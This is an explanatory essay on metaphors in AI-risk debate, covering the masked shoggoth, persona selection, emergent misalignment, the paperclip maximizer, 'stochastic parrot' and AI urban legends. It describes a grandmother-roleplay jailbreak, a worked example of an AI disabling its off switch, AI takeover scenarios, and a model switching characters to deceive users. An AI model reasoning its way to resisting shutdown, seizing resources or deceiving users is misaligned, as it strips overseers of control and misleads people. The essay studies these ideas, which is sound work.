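Alexander had assumed that RLHF turned the simulator into a good oracle or genie. After reading Janus, he decided that "GPT can only simulate". If engineers punish it for simulating bad characters, it simulates good ones, and eventually it plays the same helpful character every time. On this account, ChatGPT is playing a character when it says it is a language model, just as it would be if it said it was Darth Vader, although the first statement happens to be true.

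On this view, the danger comes from the mask and doesn't require a hidden monster. A simulator may have no goals of its own, but a character that it simulates well can have goals and act on them. Alexander gives the example of an agent trained to be helpful that takes over the world to help people more effectively, including those who don't want help.

Many people who use the picture still imagine somebody behind the mask. Willison (2025) shared a quotation which holds that Claude is fake, while "The Shoggoth is real" and has motivations that are almost impossible to understand, yet it also says that the shoggoth wants to generate text that is statistically likely to please the raters. *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI welfare, used the drawing to argue that people can't know whether the shoggoth is in agony or ecstasy, since they only ever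 talk to the mask. A commenter replied that this misreads Janus, who had rejected the idea of a player behind the roles.

### Masks all the way down

In the March 2023 LessWrong post *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, Robert_AIZI (2023) made the same point against the drawing itself. Robert_AIZI agreed that the friendly mask isn't the whole model, but thought it was also a mistake to assume that a single coherent thing lies underneath, and compared this to a shell game in which a swindler removes the ball and then invites people to bet on which shell hides it. A language model might be a pile of masks, some easier to reach than others and none of them the true one. It could play a shoggoth, but that role would be no more real than the assistant.

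Superhuman ability would not prove that a hidden mind exists either. If a scientist would answer a multiple-choice question with A or B, a doctor with A or C, and a poet with A or D, a model that averages the three will answer A, and may be right more often than any of them. Another user, RogerDearnaley, had always pictured the shoggoth as made entirely of masks and said "that's why it has all those eyes."

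The writer Gwern objected that masks don't think or compute, so something else must do the acting, and it is simpler to suppose one actor underneath. Gwern also doubted that models wear masks over masks, because so little text features a person pretending to be someone who is pretending to be someone else. That would explain why a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, works. When a user asks the chatbot to play a grandmother who recites a napalm recipe as a bedtime story, the model tends to drop the role of cautious assistant and play the grandmother instead.

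Gwern is right that something does the computing. But an actor also has a private life and concerns outside the role, and computation alone doesn't imply that a model has an equivalent. One reply kept the masks but held that the characters themselves plan and reason as the model runs them. On that view, the only constant is the process of inferring which character is speaking.

A different commenter made the best case in the thread for taking the monster seriously. The commenter argued that physics is wasteful because it works through every particle, whether or not the detail matters, while a language model has limited computing power and must choose what to represent in detail. Choosing well takes intelligence, the argument went, and a process that can simulate a genius must be at least as capable as the genius. If such a process became generally intelligent, its rules of thumb might turn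 into goals, and it would already be able to control every character it played. When Robert_AIZI asked for evidence, the commenter offered arguments from efficiency and admitted that there was "nothing decisive one way or another".

Another commenter noticed that part of the disagreement came from people using the word "goal" in two senses. Some meant only that the model's behaviour has the effect of predicting text well, which is true of any successful text predictor. Others meant that the model represents a desired outcome, compares the world with it and acts to reduce the difference. The masked shoggoth image depends on the model having a goal in the second sense, and nobody in the thread produced evidence of one.

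### Training as evidence about a character

In his course, Lambert asks whether post-training conceals a stable agent, selects one of many latent characters, or constructs a character in a system with no single self. The persona selection model is a detailed case for the second view. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and don't claim the idea is new, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

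On this theory, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This explains a strange result called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

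Suppose a model initially assigns a probability near 100% to the Assistant being competent and honest, and is then given an example of the Assistant adding a security flaw that nobody asked for. Bayes's rule multiplies the initial probability of each character the Assistant might be by the chance that this character would add such a flaw, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Probability after |
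|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 60% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 34% |

A single example raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to about a third, and that character is harmful in other conversations too. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Researchers have tried this, calling it inoculation prompting, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, reports the same remedy for a model that learned to cheat, and compares it to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

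The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The most likely character in it after training is the careless one, so the theory would also have fitted a model that merely became sloppy. Someone who already knows the result can choose numbers to match it, so predictions made in advance would be more convincing. Another case is harder to explain away. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Few people now use those bird names, so the model plausibly inferred a character from that time. A monster with alien aims would have no obvious reason to give that particular wrong number.

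Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it makes the model behave better. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it is behaving as an AI assistant. Steering a model away from the assistant end seems to make it stop identifying as an assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. The apparent monster may therefore be a stock villain learned from the training text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that this "evil" persona recurs without anyone prompting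 for it.

If the theory is right that the Assistant is a character the base model already knew, a base model should be good at understanding an assistant's intentions. An October 2026 paper, *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this prediction and reports that it held. In one of its settings, assistants have secret instructions to love owls and to express that love in every response.

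Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in the evidence from inside models. Features that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later from scratch. If so, researchers would keep finding familiar human characters even if something unfamiliar were also at work, because their tools would be most likely to miss a truly alien mechanism.

### From the shoggoth to the operating system

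A theory about the Assistant's character can be correct but incomplete, so Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by the chatbot. They place the possible answers on a spectrum, with the masked shoggoth at one end. In that view, the language model is like an actor who could use the role of Hamlet to demand higher pay for actors, except that the model's mind isn't remotely human.

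The operating system view is at the other end. It holds that the language model runs a simulation containing the Assistant, and that only the Assistant has goals. The model does not puppet the Assistant any more than the laws of physics puppet people. On this view, post-training may make small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but these do not amount to a new agent.

The router falls between the two. The paper illustrates it as a small shoggoth operating a carousel of masks. Suppose a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Engineers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the user gets a deceptive answer although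 neither character has lied, and an inspector who searched the characters for dishonesty would find none. A company that rewarded its chatbot for keeping users engaged might similarly end up with a mechanism that switches to whichever character holds their attention.

In the paper's most interesting experiment, the researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the model. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off as the coin lands, and the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model behind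 Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

This result counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still purely a text predictor, since the odds of a fair coin don't depend on which task Claude prefers. It doesn't show whether the preference belongs to the Assistant or to the underlying language model. On the shoggoth view, the language model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to tell stories in which things tend to go the Assistant's way. Even on the shoggoth view, the aims in this experiment are hardly alien, because the model prefers solving a dice problem to poisoning a city.

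Marks and colleagues leave the question open because their observations fit several of these views and their more general arguments support different ones. Training can probably reuse a character the model can already play more easily than it can build a new agent from nothing, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But game-playing networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from a random start, with no human characters to borrow, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour by itself. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how much new ability post-training adds to a language model. The researchers didn't notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an intuition. They expect further growth to allow more agency outside any character.

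The answer affects what developers should do. If the operating system view is right, they can make a chatbot safe mostly by giving the Assistant a good character, but if the shoggoth view is right, the same work might improve only the mask. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical reply about artificial superintelligence, accepts that choosing a character has worked well so far. But it calls Anthropic's apparent reliance on the method risky, arguing that the theory doesn't fully explain how AI behaves now or how it will behave in future.

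## How slogans compress arguments about AI risk

The masked shoggoth began as a picture, and people worked out arguments from it later. Several well-known slogans about AI instead began as written arguments. Other people picked up a short phrase from each one, and the phrase reached many more people than the argument did. People who know only the phrase have to guess at the reasoning, and they often make the same mistake.

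### Bostrom's paperclips and Yudkowsky's

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because it is far more capable than people, it turns the whole Earth into paperclips or the means of making them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or it might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, which leads it to convert the Earth and then growing parts of space into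 paperclip factories.

People who know only the paperclip example may be surprised by the rest of the paper. Bostrom argued that the resistance to changing goals that makes a paperclip maximizer dangerous would also keep a friendly superintelligence friendly, since a machine that wants to help people has no reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help them survive other inventions, such as nanotechnology weapons.

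Bostrom may not have been the first to use the paperclip example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the podcaster Sam Harris that, as far as he knew, he had come up with it himself on a mailing list, though it could have been Bostrom (MIRI, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI*, 2018). Someone on the list had asked what right people had to constrain minds smarter than their own, since they would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might end up with "a randomly rolled utility function", an arbitrary rule for scoring outcomes, and that the highest score might go to a tiny molecular shape that happened to look like a paperclip.

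In that version, the builders want something other than paperclips but fail to make it the machine's goal. Yudkowsky chose paperclips to stand for anything that would seem pointless even to a person with very broad sympathies.

### The premises

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out two premises behind the example. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit in principle on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

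To make the thesis more intuitive, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would make many paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. An AI that valued paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans without being paid.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and it doesn't predict which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom qualifies it by noting that a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky adds that some minds, including human ones, change their values as they become smarter.

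The second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a line that compresses the point well: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Unlike "paperclip maximizer," it includes the reason as well as the conclusion.

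Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, but there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off after day 10. If it leaves the switch alone, it will make 550 paperclips on average (half of 100 plus half of 1,000). If it spends the first five days disabling the switch, it will make 950 in the remaining 95 days. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, or as many vaccines, will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or grudge against its owners.

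Two changes to the example reverse the result. A machine whose goal is only 50 paperclips finishes on day 5 and gains nothing by disabling the switch. If a failed attempt means the owners shut the machine down before it has made anything, disabling the switch is worth attempting only when the chance of success exceeds about 58% (550 divided by 950). Below that, a machine with the same goal leaves the switch alone. People who accept the argument are therefore only partly reassured when weak systems behave well, which also makes the argument harder to test.

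Bostrom also lists reasons an agent might change its own goals. For instance, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals with it.

Together, the two theses establish only that a paperclip maximizer is possible and would be dangerous. To conclude that real AI development could end this way, one also has to believe that engineers can't reliably give a powerful system the goals they intend, and that nobody could stop it once it had the wrong ones. Yudkowsky worries mainly about the difficulty of instilling goals, which the phrase "paperclip maximizer" doesn't mention.

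### The stupid machine

The LessWrong post *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* retells the story in its usual form. John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, for as many paperclips as she can get. Mary empties his bank account, opens factories, turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips and kills everyone so that nobody can switch her off. The obvious lesson is that John should have asked for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a box of 100.

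People with quite different opinions of the argument often use this version. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun introduces the paperclip maximizer as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. The techyes news article *AI paperclips thought experiment game* (2017) suggests that an AI with common sense might ask how many paperclips the user wants. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, which is hostile to Bostrom, describes a machine that misunderstands its instructions.

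The LessWrong post distinguishes outer misalignment, where John fails to ask for what he really wants, from inner misalignment, where Mary doesn't care what John asked for, perhaps because training unintentionally gave her a taste for paperclips. With inner misalignment, John gets mountains of paperclips whether he asks for ten of them or for a holiday in Bali. Wording the request more carefully helps only with outer misalignment.

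Yudkowsky has complained about the factory version of the paperclip story in particular. He told Harris that Google's staff are "not dumb enough" to create an AI and give it the job of making paperclips. He expects the first AI with general human abilities to come from a lab that is trying to build one, just as the first aeroplane didn't assemble itself in a junk heap.

Yudkowsky also described two kinds of listener who resist the paperclip argument. Those who admire intelligence can't see why something so clever would bother with paperclips. Those who think of AI as lifeless and obedient accept that it would keep making paperclips, but not that it would become powerful. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said on Harris's podcast that he would simply unplug such a machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine being the clever one in the box, with a slower mind pointing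 a gun at him, and that he would be unlikely to begin by announcing his demands.

The machine in the example seems both brilliant and idiotic. The argument depends on readers accepting that the machine is intelligent and that its goal is worthless to people. But the easiest way to resolve the apparent contradiction is to decide that the machine is an idiot, which turns the example into a decent joke about computers.

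The public is only partly to blame for the misreading. Bostrom's 2003 paper includes paperclip factories and a mistake by programmers, and Yudkowsky's explanation to Harris came many years after the mailing-list exchange. Paperclips are also everyday objects, so people imagine a company that makes them and a customer who buys them.

LessWrong's reference page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that the name was changed to keep readers from assuming that someone had told the AI to make paperclips. Nobody would request squiggles, so readers have to ask how an AI came to want them. The new name seems to have had little uptake elsewhere. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), a trade explainer, still uses paperclips, although it explains instrumental convergence correctly. Paperclips also appear in office pranks at AI companies and in chatbots'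 writing.

A badly specified goal is still a real problem. LessWrong's entry describes an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, by rearranging everyone's face. But someone who knows only this problem will probably want better instructions and measures, and may see no need for research into what goals a model has actually learned.

### Learning the argument by playing it

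*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, puts the player in the AI's position. Lantz released it on 9 October 2017, and Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days. *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, gives a later figure of two million.

The game opens with a counter and a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the paperclips, buys wire and soon buys machines that make paperclips automatically. Further growth depends on computing power, which humans allow the AI only as they come to trust it. A cure for male baldness earns 20 points of trust, and world peace earns 12. The player can also research hypnosis, at first to improve marketing. Later the player releases "hypnodrones", which end human control, and the Earth becomes about six octillion grams of raw material. Self-copying probes then convert the rest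 of the universe. The final count is about 30 septendecillion paperclips, or 3 followed by 55 zeros.

Players don't start out wanting power, but they find that processors, trust and freedom from human owners all make the number rise faster. In this way they work out instrumental convergence for themselves. They also experience something close to orthogonality, because they are intelligent people spending an evening on a goal they know is worthless. Lantz told Wired that an addictive game lets people feel what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal".

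Late in the game, the player decides how much independence to give the probes. Independent probes work better, but some undergo "value drift", stop serving the paperclip mission and attack the others. The player now has the same problem the humans had at the start, and has a reason to guard the original goal. Yudkowsky, who spent some hours playing an early version, praised the game for making its AI strategic. The AI waits until its hypnodrones are ready before moving against humanity, so there is no long war.

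Wired's reporter got stuck before that point for lack of in-game memory. Lantz suggested adding more through the browser's programming console, and the reporter did so and destroyed the game's world. The episode shows on a small scale how a player who cares about a goal may get resources for it outside the intended rules.

The game is less helpful for understanding where a dangerous goal might come from. The first button has the word "paperclips" on it, and the early stages are about running a paperclip business, which is the version Yudkowsky considers a distortion. Players learn what a fixed goal can lead to, but they never see training produce a goal that nobody chose. They can also take the game to be about something else. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) treats it as an exercise in thinking like a computer, and a reviewer quoted in the 50 Years of Text Games history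 saw a parallel with capitalism. We therefore can't tell from the number of players how many came away with the argument about AI.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

Critics of the AI industry have a famous image of their own, the "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They claimed that a language model strings words together according to how often they go together in its training text, without any connection to what the words mean, and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

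The paper also argued that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are often not the people who benefit from the models. It said that collections of internet text are too large to inspect properly, and that models absorb the prejudices in them. It added that fluent text can mislead people who assume somebody meant it.

These harms mostly don't depend on the claim about meaning. A model that understood every word could still use too much electricity or repeat slurs. But the phrase "stochastic parrot" doesn't mention energy, prejudice or who is harmed. It suggests a bird that repeats what it hears, and people now often use it to mean that language models can't do anything new or difficult.

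Goujon and Ricci place the parrot among several mechanical and organic analogies that people proposed as language models spread, including a comparison to programs that compress files. In an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni describe "strategic polysemy", in which a term keeps both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one. Their examples, such as "hallucination" and "agent", can make software sound human. "Parrot" can do the reverse, because someone may defend the narrow claim about meaning while listeners hear a broad claim about ability.

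In 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shrugged off the accusation that language models are "stochastic parrots" by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) interprets the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claims.

Bender's position in that article is much the same as in 2021. She writes that chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She compares them to ELIZA, a 1966 program that answered "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender's explanation is that people can make sense of language only by imagining a mind behind it, and that they do this by reflex even when no mind is there.

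She applies the same explanation to reports that language models reason. Developers infer general abilities from success on a limited set of test questions, and she suggests they may be mistaking the modelling of word patterns for reasoning. She still stresses the human work behind AI, citing an estimate that about 80% of the effort of building a machine-learning product goes into data work, much of it badly paid.

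### What the proofs of 2026 change

Bender's article dates from January 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

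"Stochastic parrot" is now wrong as a claim about what models can't do, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat. The ELIZA effect can't explain the result either, because a proof checker doesn't imagine a mind behind the text or give it the benefit of the doubt. Bender asks for severe tests of AI systems, and few are more severe than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the approach, at least until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). His guidance matters for who deserves credit, but a system that only repeated its training text could not have outpaced him.

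The claim about meaning is harder to settle with a proof checked in Lean, because Lean checks that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, which is itself a matter of form. A philosopher could still maintain that Claude manipulates symbols without knowing what a prime number is. But then nobody could infer from "only manipulating form" what a model will be unable to do. If a system that only manipulates form can prove the Riemann hypothesis, people who want to use the phrase as a warning have to say which tasks require meaning and why.

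Even correct proofs don't show whether data workers are underpaid or chatbots give prejudiced answers, so Bender's evidence on these social harms needs to be assessed separately.

LessWrong's paperclip entry happens to include a variant about the same theorem, in which an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis might convert all available matter into computer processors. Claude helped to solve it without doing this, which is good evidence against the crude idea that any capable AI with a hard goal will immediately seize the world's resources. It's much weaker evidence against the full argument, which concerns a system that pursues one goal above everything else and is strong enough to defeat its owners. The proof also gives people less reason to doubt that machines could become so capable, as Yudkowsky's second group of listeners did.

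### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is funny because nobody has even landed on Mars, so worrying about crowding there skips many steps and seems out of proportion.

Andrew Ng accepted that dangerous AI might exist one day, but compared worrying about it now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes that the danger is far off, that there will be time to deal with it once it comes closer, and that present effort is better spent elsewhere. None of these assumptions follows from the others. A distant problem can still deserve early work if finding a solution would take longer than the problem takes to arrive.

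Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) by changing the analogy. He argued that companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, so the better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His version turns the Mars comparison into an argument for preparing early, but it assumes that the companies are likely to succeed, which was one of the points in dispute.

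The 2026 proofs are evidence against the idea that highly capable AI is far off. They don't establish that such systems will turn against people, or that a solution would come too late. But someone who repeats Ng's line about overpopulation on Mars now needs a reason beyond the comparison itself to think the danger is still distant.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares gave their 2025 book a title that works as a slogan, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Unlike "paperclip maximizer", the title makes a claim that people can dispute, and it also suggests a policy. If everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence, beating a rival company or country to it doesn't help, and everyone has a reason to stop.

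The book's stated thesis is narrower than its title. It covers only superintelligence built with methods and an understanding of AI at all like today's. Readers who miss those limits may think the two men consider safe superintelligence impossible in principle.

Harris (2025) interviewed both of them about the book in *Can We Survive AI?*, an episode of the podcast Making Sense, and the transcript includes several of their premises. One is that engineers produce a modern AI by a process "more like growing an organism" than writing code line by line. Another is that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to recognise that survival is useful. They also hold that nobody is close to being able to give an AI a direction that would still hold once it became superintelligent.

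One defender is Max Harms, who also works at MIRI. In an interview with Wilbin, Harms argued that any ambitious goals for the world, even good ones, would become distorted as an AI improved itself. He thinks the only safe design is an AI with no such goals, which defers to its operators and lets them modify it or shut it down. His proposal shows why the limits on the thesis matter, because he shares the book's fears but thinks there is a kind of machine worth trying to build.

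Some people who take the danger seriously have criticized the book. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that it moves too easily from claiming that an AI's goals will be imperfect to claiming that they will be catastrophic. A chatbot that flatters its users has picked up a behavior its developers didn't want, but it doesn't follow that a more capable version would kill people. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that its argument depends on AI advancing so suddenly that lessons from weaker systems no longer apply, and that the book does too little to defend this assumption.

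Much of the disagreement is about whether small errors in an AI's values would have only small effects. LessWrong's squiggle entry holds that seemingly minor departures from human values could lose most of what people care about once a machine has full control of the future. MacAskill doubts that this follows. Neither position fits in a title, and readers can't tell from "everyone dies" that the size of the error is in question.

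### A test for people who repeat a slogan

A reader can test whether someone who uses one of these phrases understands it by asking them to state its premises and what would refute them, preferably without using the phrase. *Danger of suggestive terminology*, an essay by a LessWrong contributor, warns about a related habit in AI research, where a programmer labels part of a program "goal" or "understand" and the label makes the program seem to have a goal or to understand. "It's a stochastic parrot" can similarly sound like an explanation when the speaker has only renamed the system.

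| Phrase | A premise the speaker should be able to state | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Greater capability doesn't by itself bring goals that people would approve of | Systems that reliably acquire better goals as they become more capable, without separate training for it |
| Stochastic parrot, as a denial of ability | A model that lacks meaning can't perform some stated task | A model that performs the task under a test that leaves no room for generous interpretation |
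| Overpopulation on Mars | People will have time to solve the problem when it gets closer | Dangerous abilities arriving before reliable ways to control them |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Methods like today's can't give a superintelligence safe goals | Control methods that keep working on systems strong enough to defeat them |

The claim in the last row is hard to test because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive experiment would kill the people waiting for the result. We can still ask them and their critics for predictions about weaker systems, such as which control methods will stop working as models improve. But if someone treats good behaviour as a sign that a model is hiding its goals, and bad behaviour as confirmation of the danger, then no behaviour could count against their claim.

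Someone who repeats a slogan about AI risk but can't explain the argument behind it may still be right. Most people who know that the Earth goes round the Sun couldn't give the evidence, but they have good reason to trust astronomers, who agree about it. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a listener who hears a slogan from someone who can't explain it learns which side that person trusts, but little about who is right.

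## How AI incidents turn into scary stories and funny stories

An AI incident loses the conditions of the original test as people retell it, much as an argument loses its premises when it becomes a slogan. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built a program that sorted photographs of dogs and wolves by looking for snow in the background. They trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the flaw when a second program showed them what the first was relying on. The next year, an article about data science described the flaw as an accident, saying the network had "learned incorrectly".

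The article's author had probably remembered the snow and forgotten the purpose, because the snow makes a better story. People who retell AI incidents often leave out the instructions and the human help in the same way, because these details slow the story down. The machine's behaviour then has no obvious cause, so tellers give the machine a motive. They also replace a named team with "researchers" or "the army", so listeners can no longer look up what happened. Funny stories leave out the same details, but they usually add a gullible user instead of a scheming machine.

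### The network that learned the weather

The writer Gwern caught the dog-and-wolf mistake while researching a much older story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts the photographs perfectly, including some it hasn't seen before, but then fails on a new set. Someone eventually notices that the weather was different in the tank pictures, and that the network had learned to recognise that instead. Teachers use the story to explain dataset bias, in which the training examples contain an accidental clue and the program learns it instead of the task.

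Gwern's collection of printed versions starts in 1992. Five of them show how much the details change:

| Where the story appeared | What the network had really learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| An article on neural networks, 1992 | Shadows, because the tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| A university lecture, 2002 | Picture quality, because friendly tanks had flattering photographs and enemy tanks had fuzzy spy photographs | Unmanned tanks fired wildly on hazy days |
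| A statistics textbook, 2007 | Arizona sunshine for NATO tanks and winter gloom for Warsaw Pact tanks | A live demonstration for the military failed |
| An interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, 2011 | The darkness of one roll of film, which a laboratory had developed differently | The team noticed within hours |
| A beginner's guide to AI, 2012 | The angle of the shadows, because the tanks were there only in the morning | The network answered "tank" when a sand dune hid the tank completely |

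Versions of the story about a neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks differ on which photos were sunny. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of neural networks.

Many tellers warn that the story may be untrue and tell it anyway, and the warnings can disappear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the story a "legend" in the 1992 article he wrote with his brother Stuart. In his book of the same year, he told it in nearly the same words but left out "legend". Jeff Kaufman noticed the change. His *Detecting Tanks* describes a separate search for the story's source, which turned up a promising set of military images. He had to rule them out because the story was already in print by 1992.

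The best candidate for the origin of the tank story is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Gwern thinks the speaker was presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on tank recognition in 1964. A 1962 report from their project describes a processing step that removed overall brightness from the images. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have prevented the researchers from answering Fredkin in public. Gwern suggests that people in the audience repeated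 the question as a good point about method, and that it eventually came to be told as fact.

This reconstruction is better supported than any version of the legend, even though it depends on one man's memory of an event half a century earlier and on Gwern's assumption that Fredkin would have heard if anyone had proved him right.

Dataset bias is a real problem. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The program did surprisingly well until a map of the image areas it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His story has the same moral as the tank story, but it comes from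 a named witness and includes a remedy, which is to photograph the specimens in random order.

Gwern argues that people should stop telling the tank story, even as a parable, because it makes AI systems seem like toys whose failures are easy to see and rather amusing. A capable system with a badly chosen goal could do much more damage, and adding photographs would not correct its goal. Nobody seems to have tested whether the story makes people complacent, but teachers who can use Dietterich's insect example have little need for it.

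### The bots' language and the drone's operator

In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that negotiate in English. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each bot valued differently. The bots first learned from negotiations between people and then practised against another bot, earning points for the items they won. When both bots kept learning, their sentences drifted from English, because they earned no points for writing sentences a person could understand. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one bot learn at a time and kept the other fixed.

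By the end of July, news outlets were reporting that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language. The stories presented a routine adjustment as an emergency and gibberish as a secret code. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The June paper had already described the fix, so the supposed emergency was over before the public heard about it. Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had argued publicly about the dangers of AI that same week, which probably helped the story spread.

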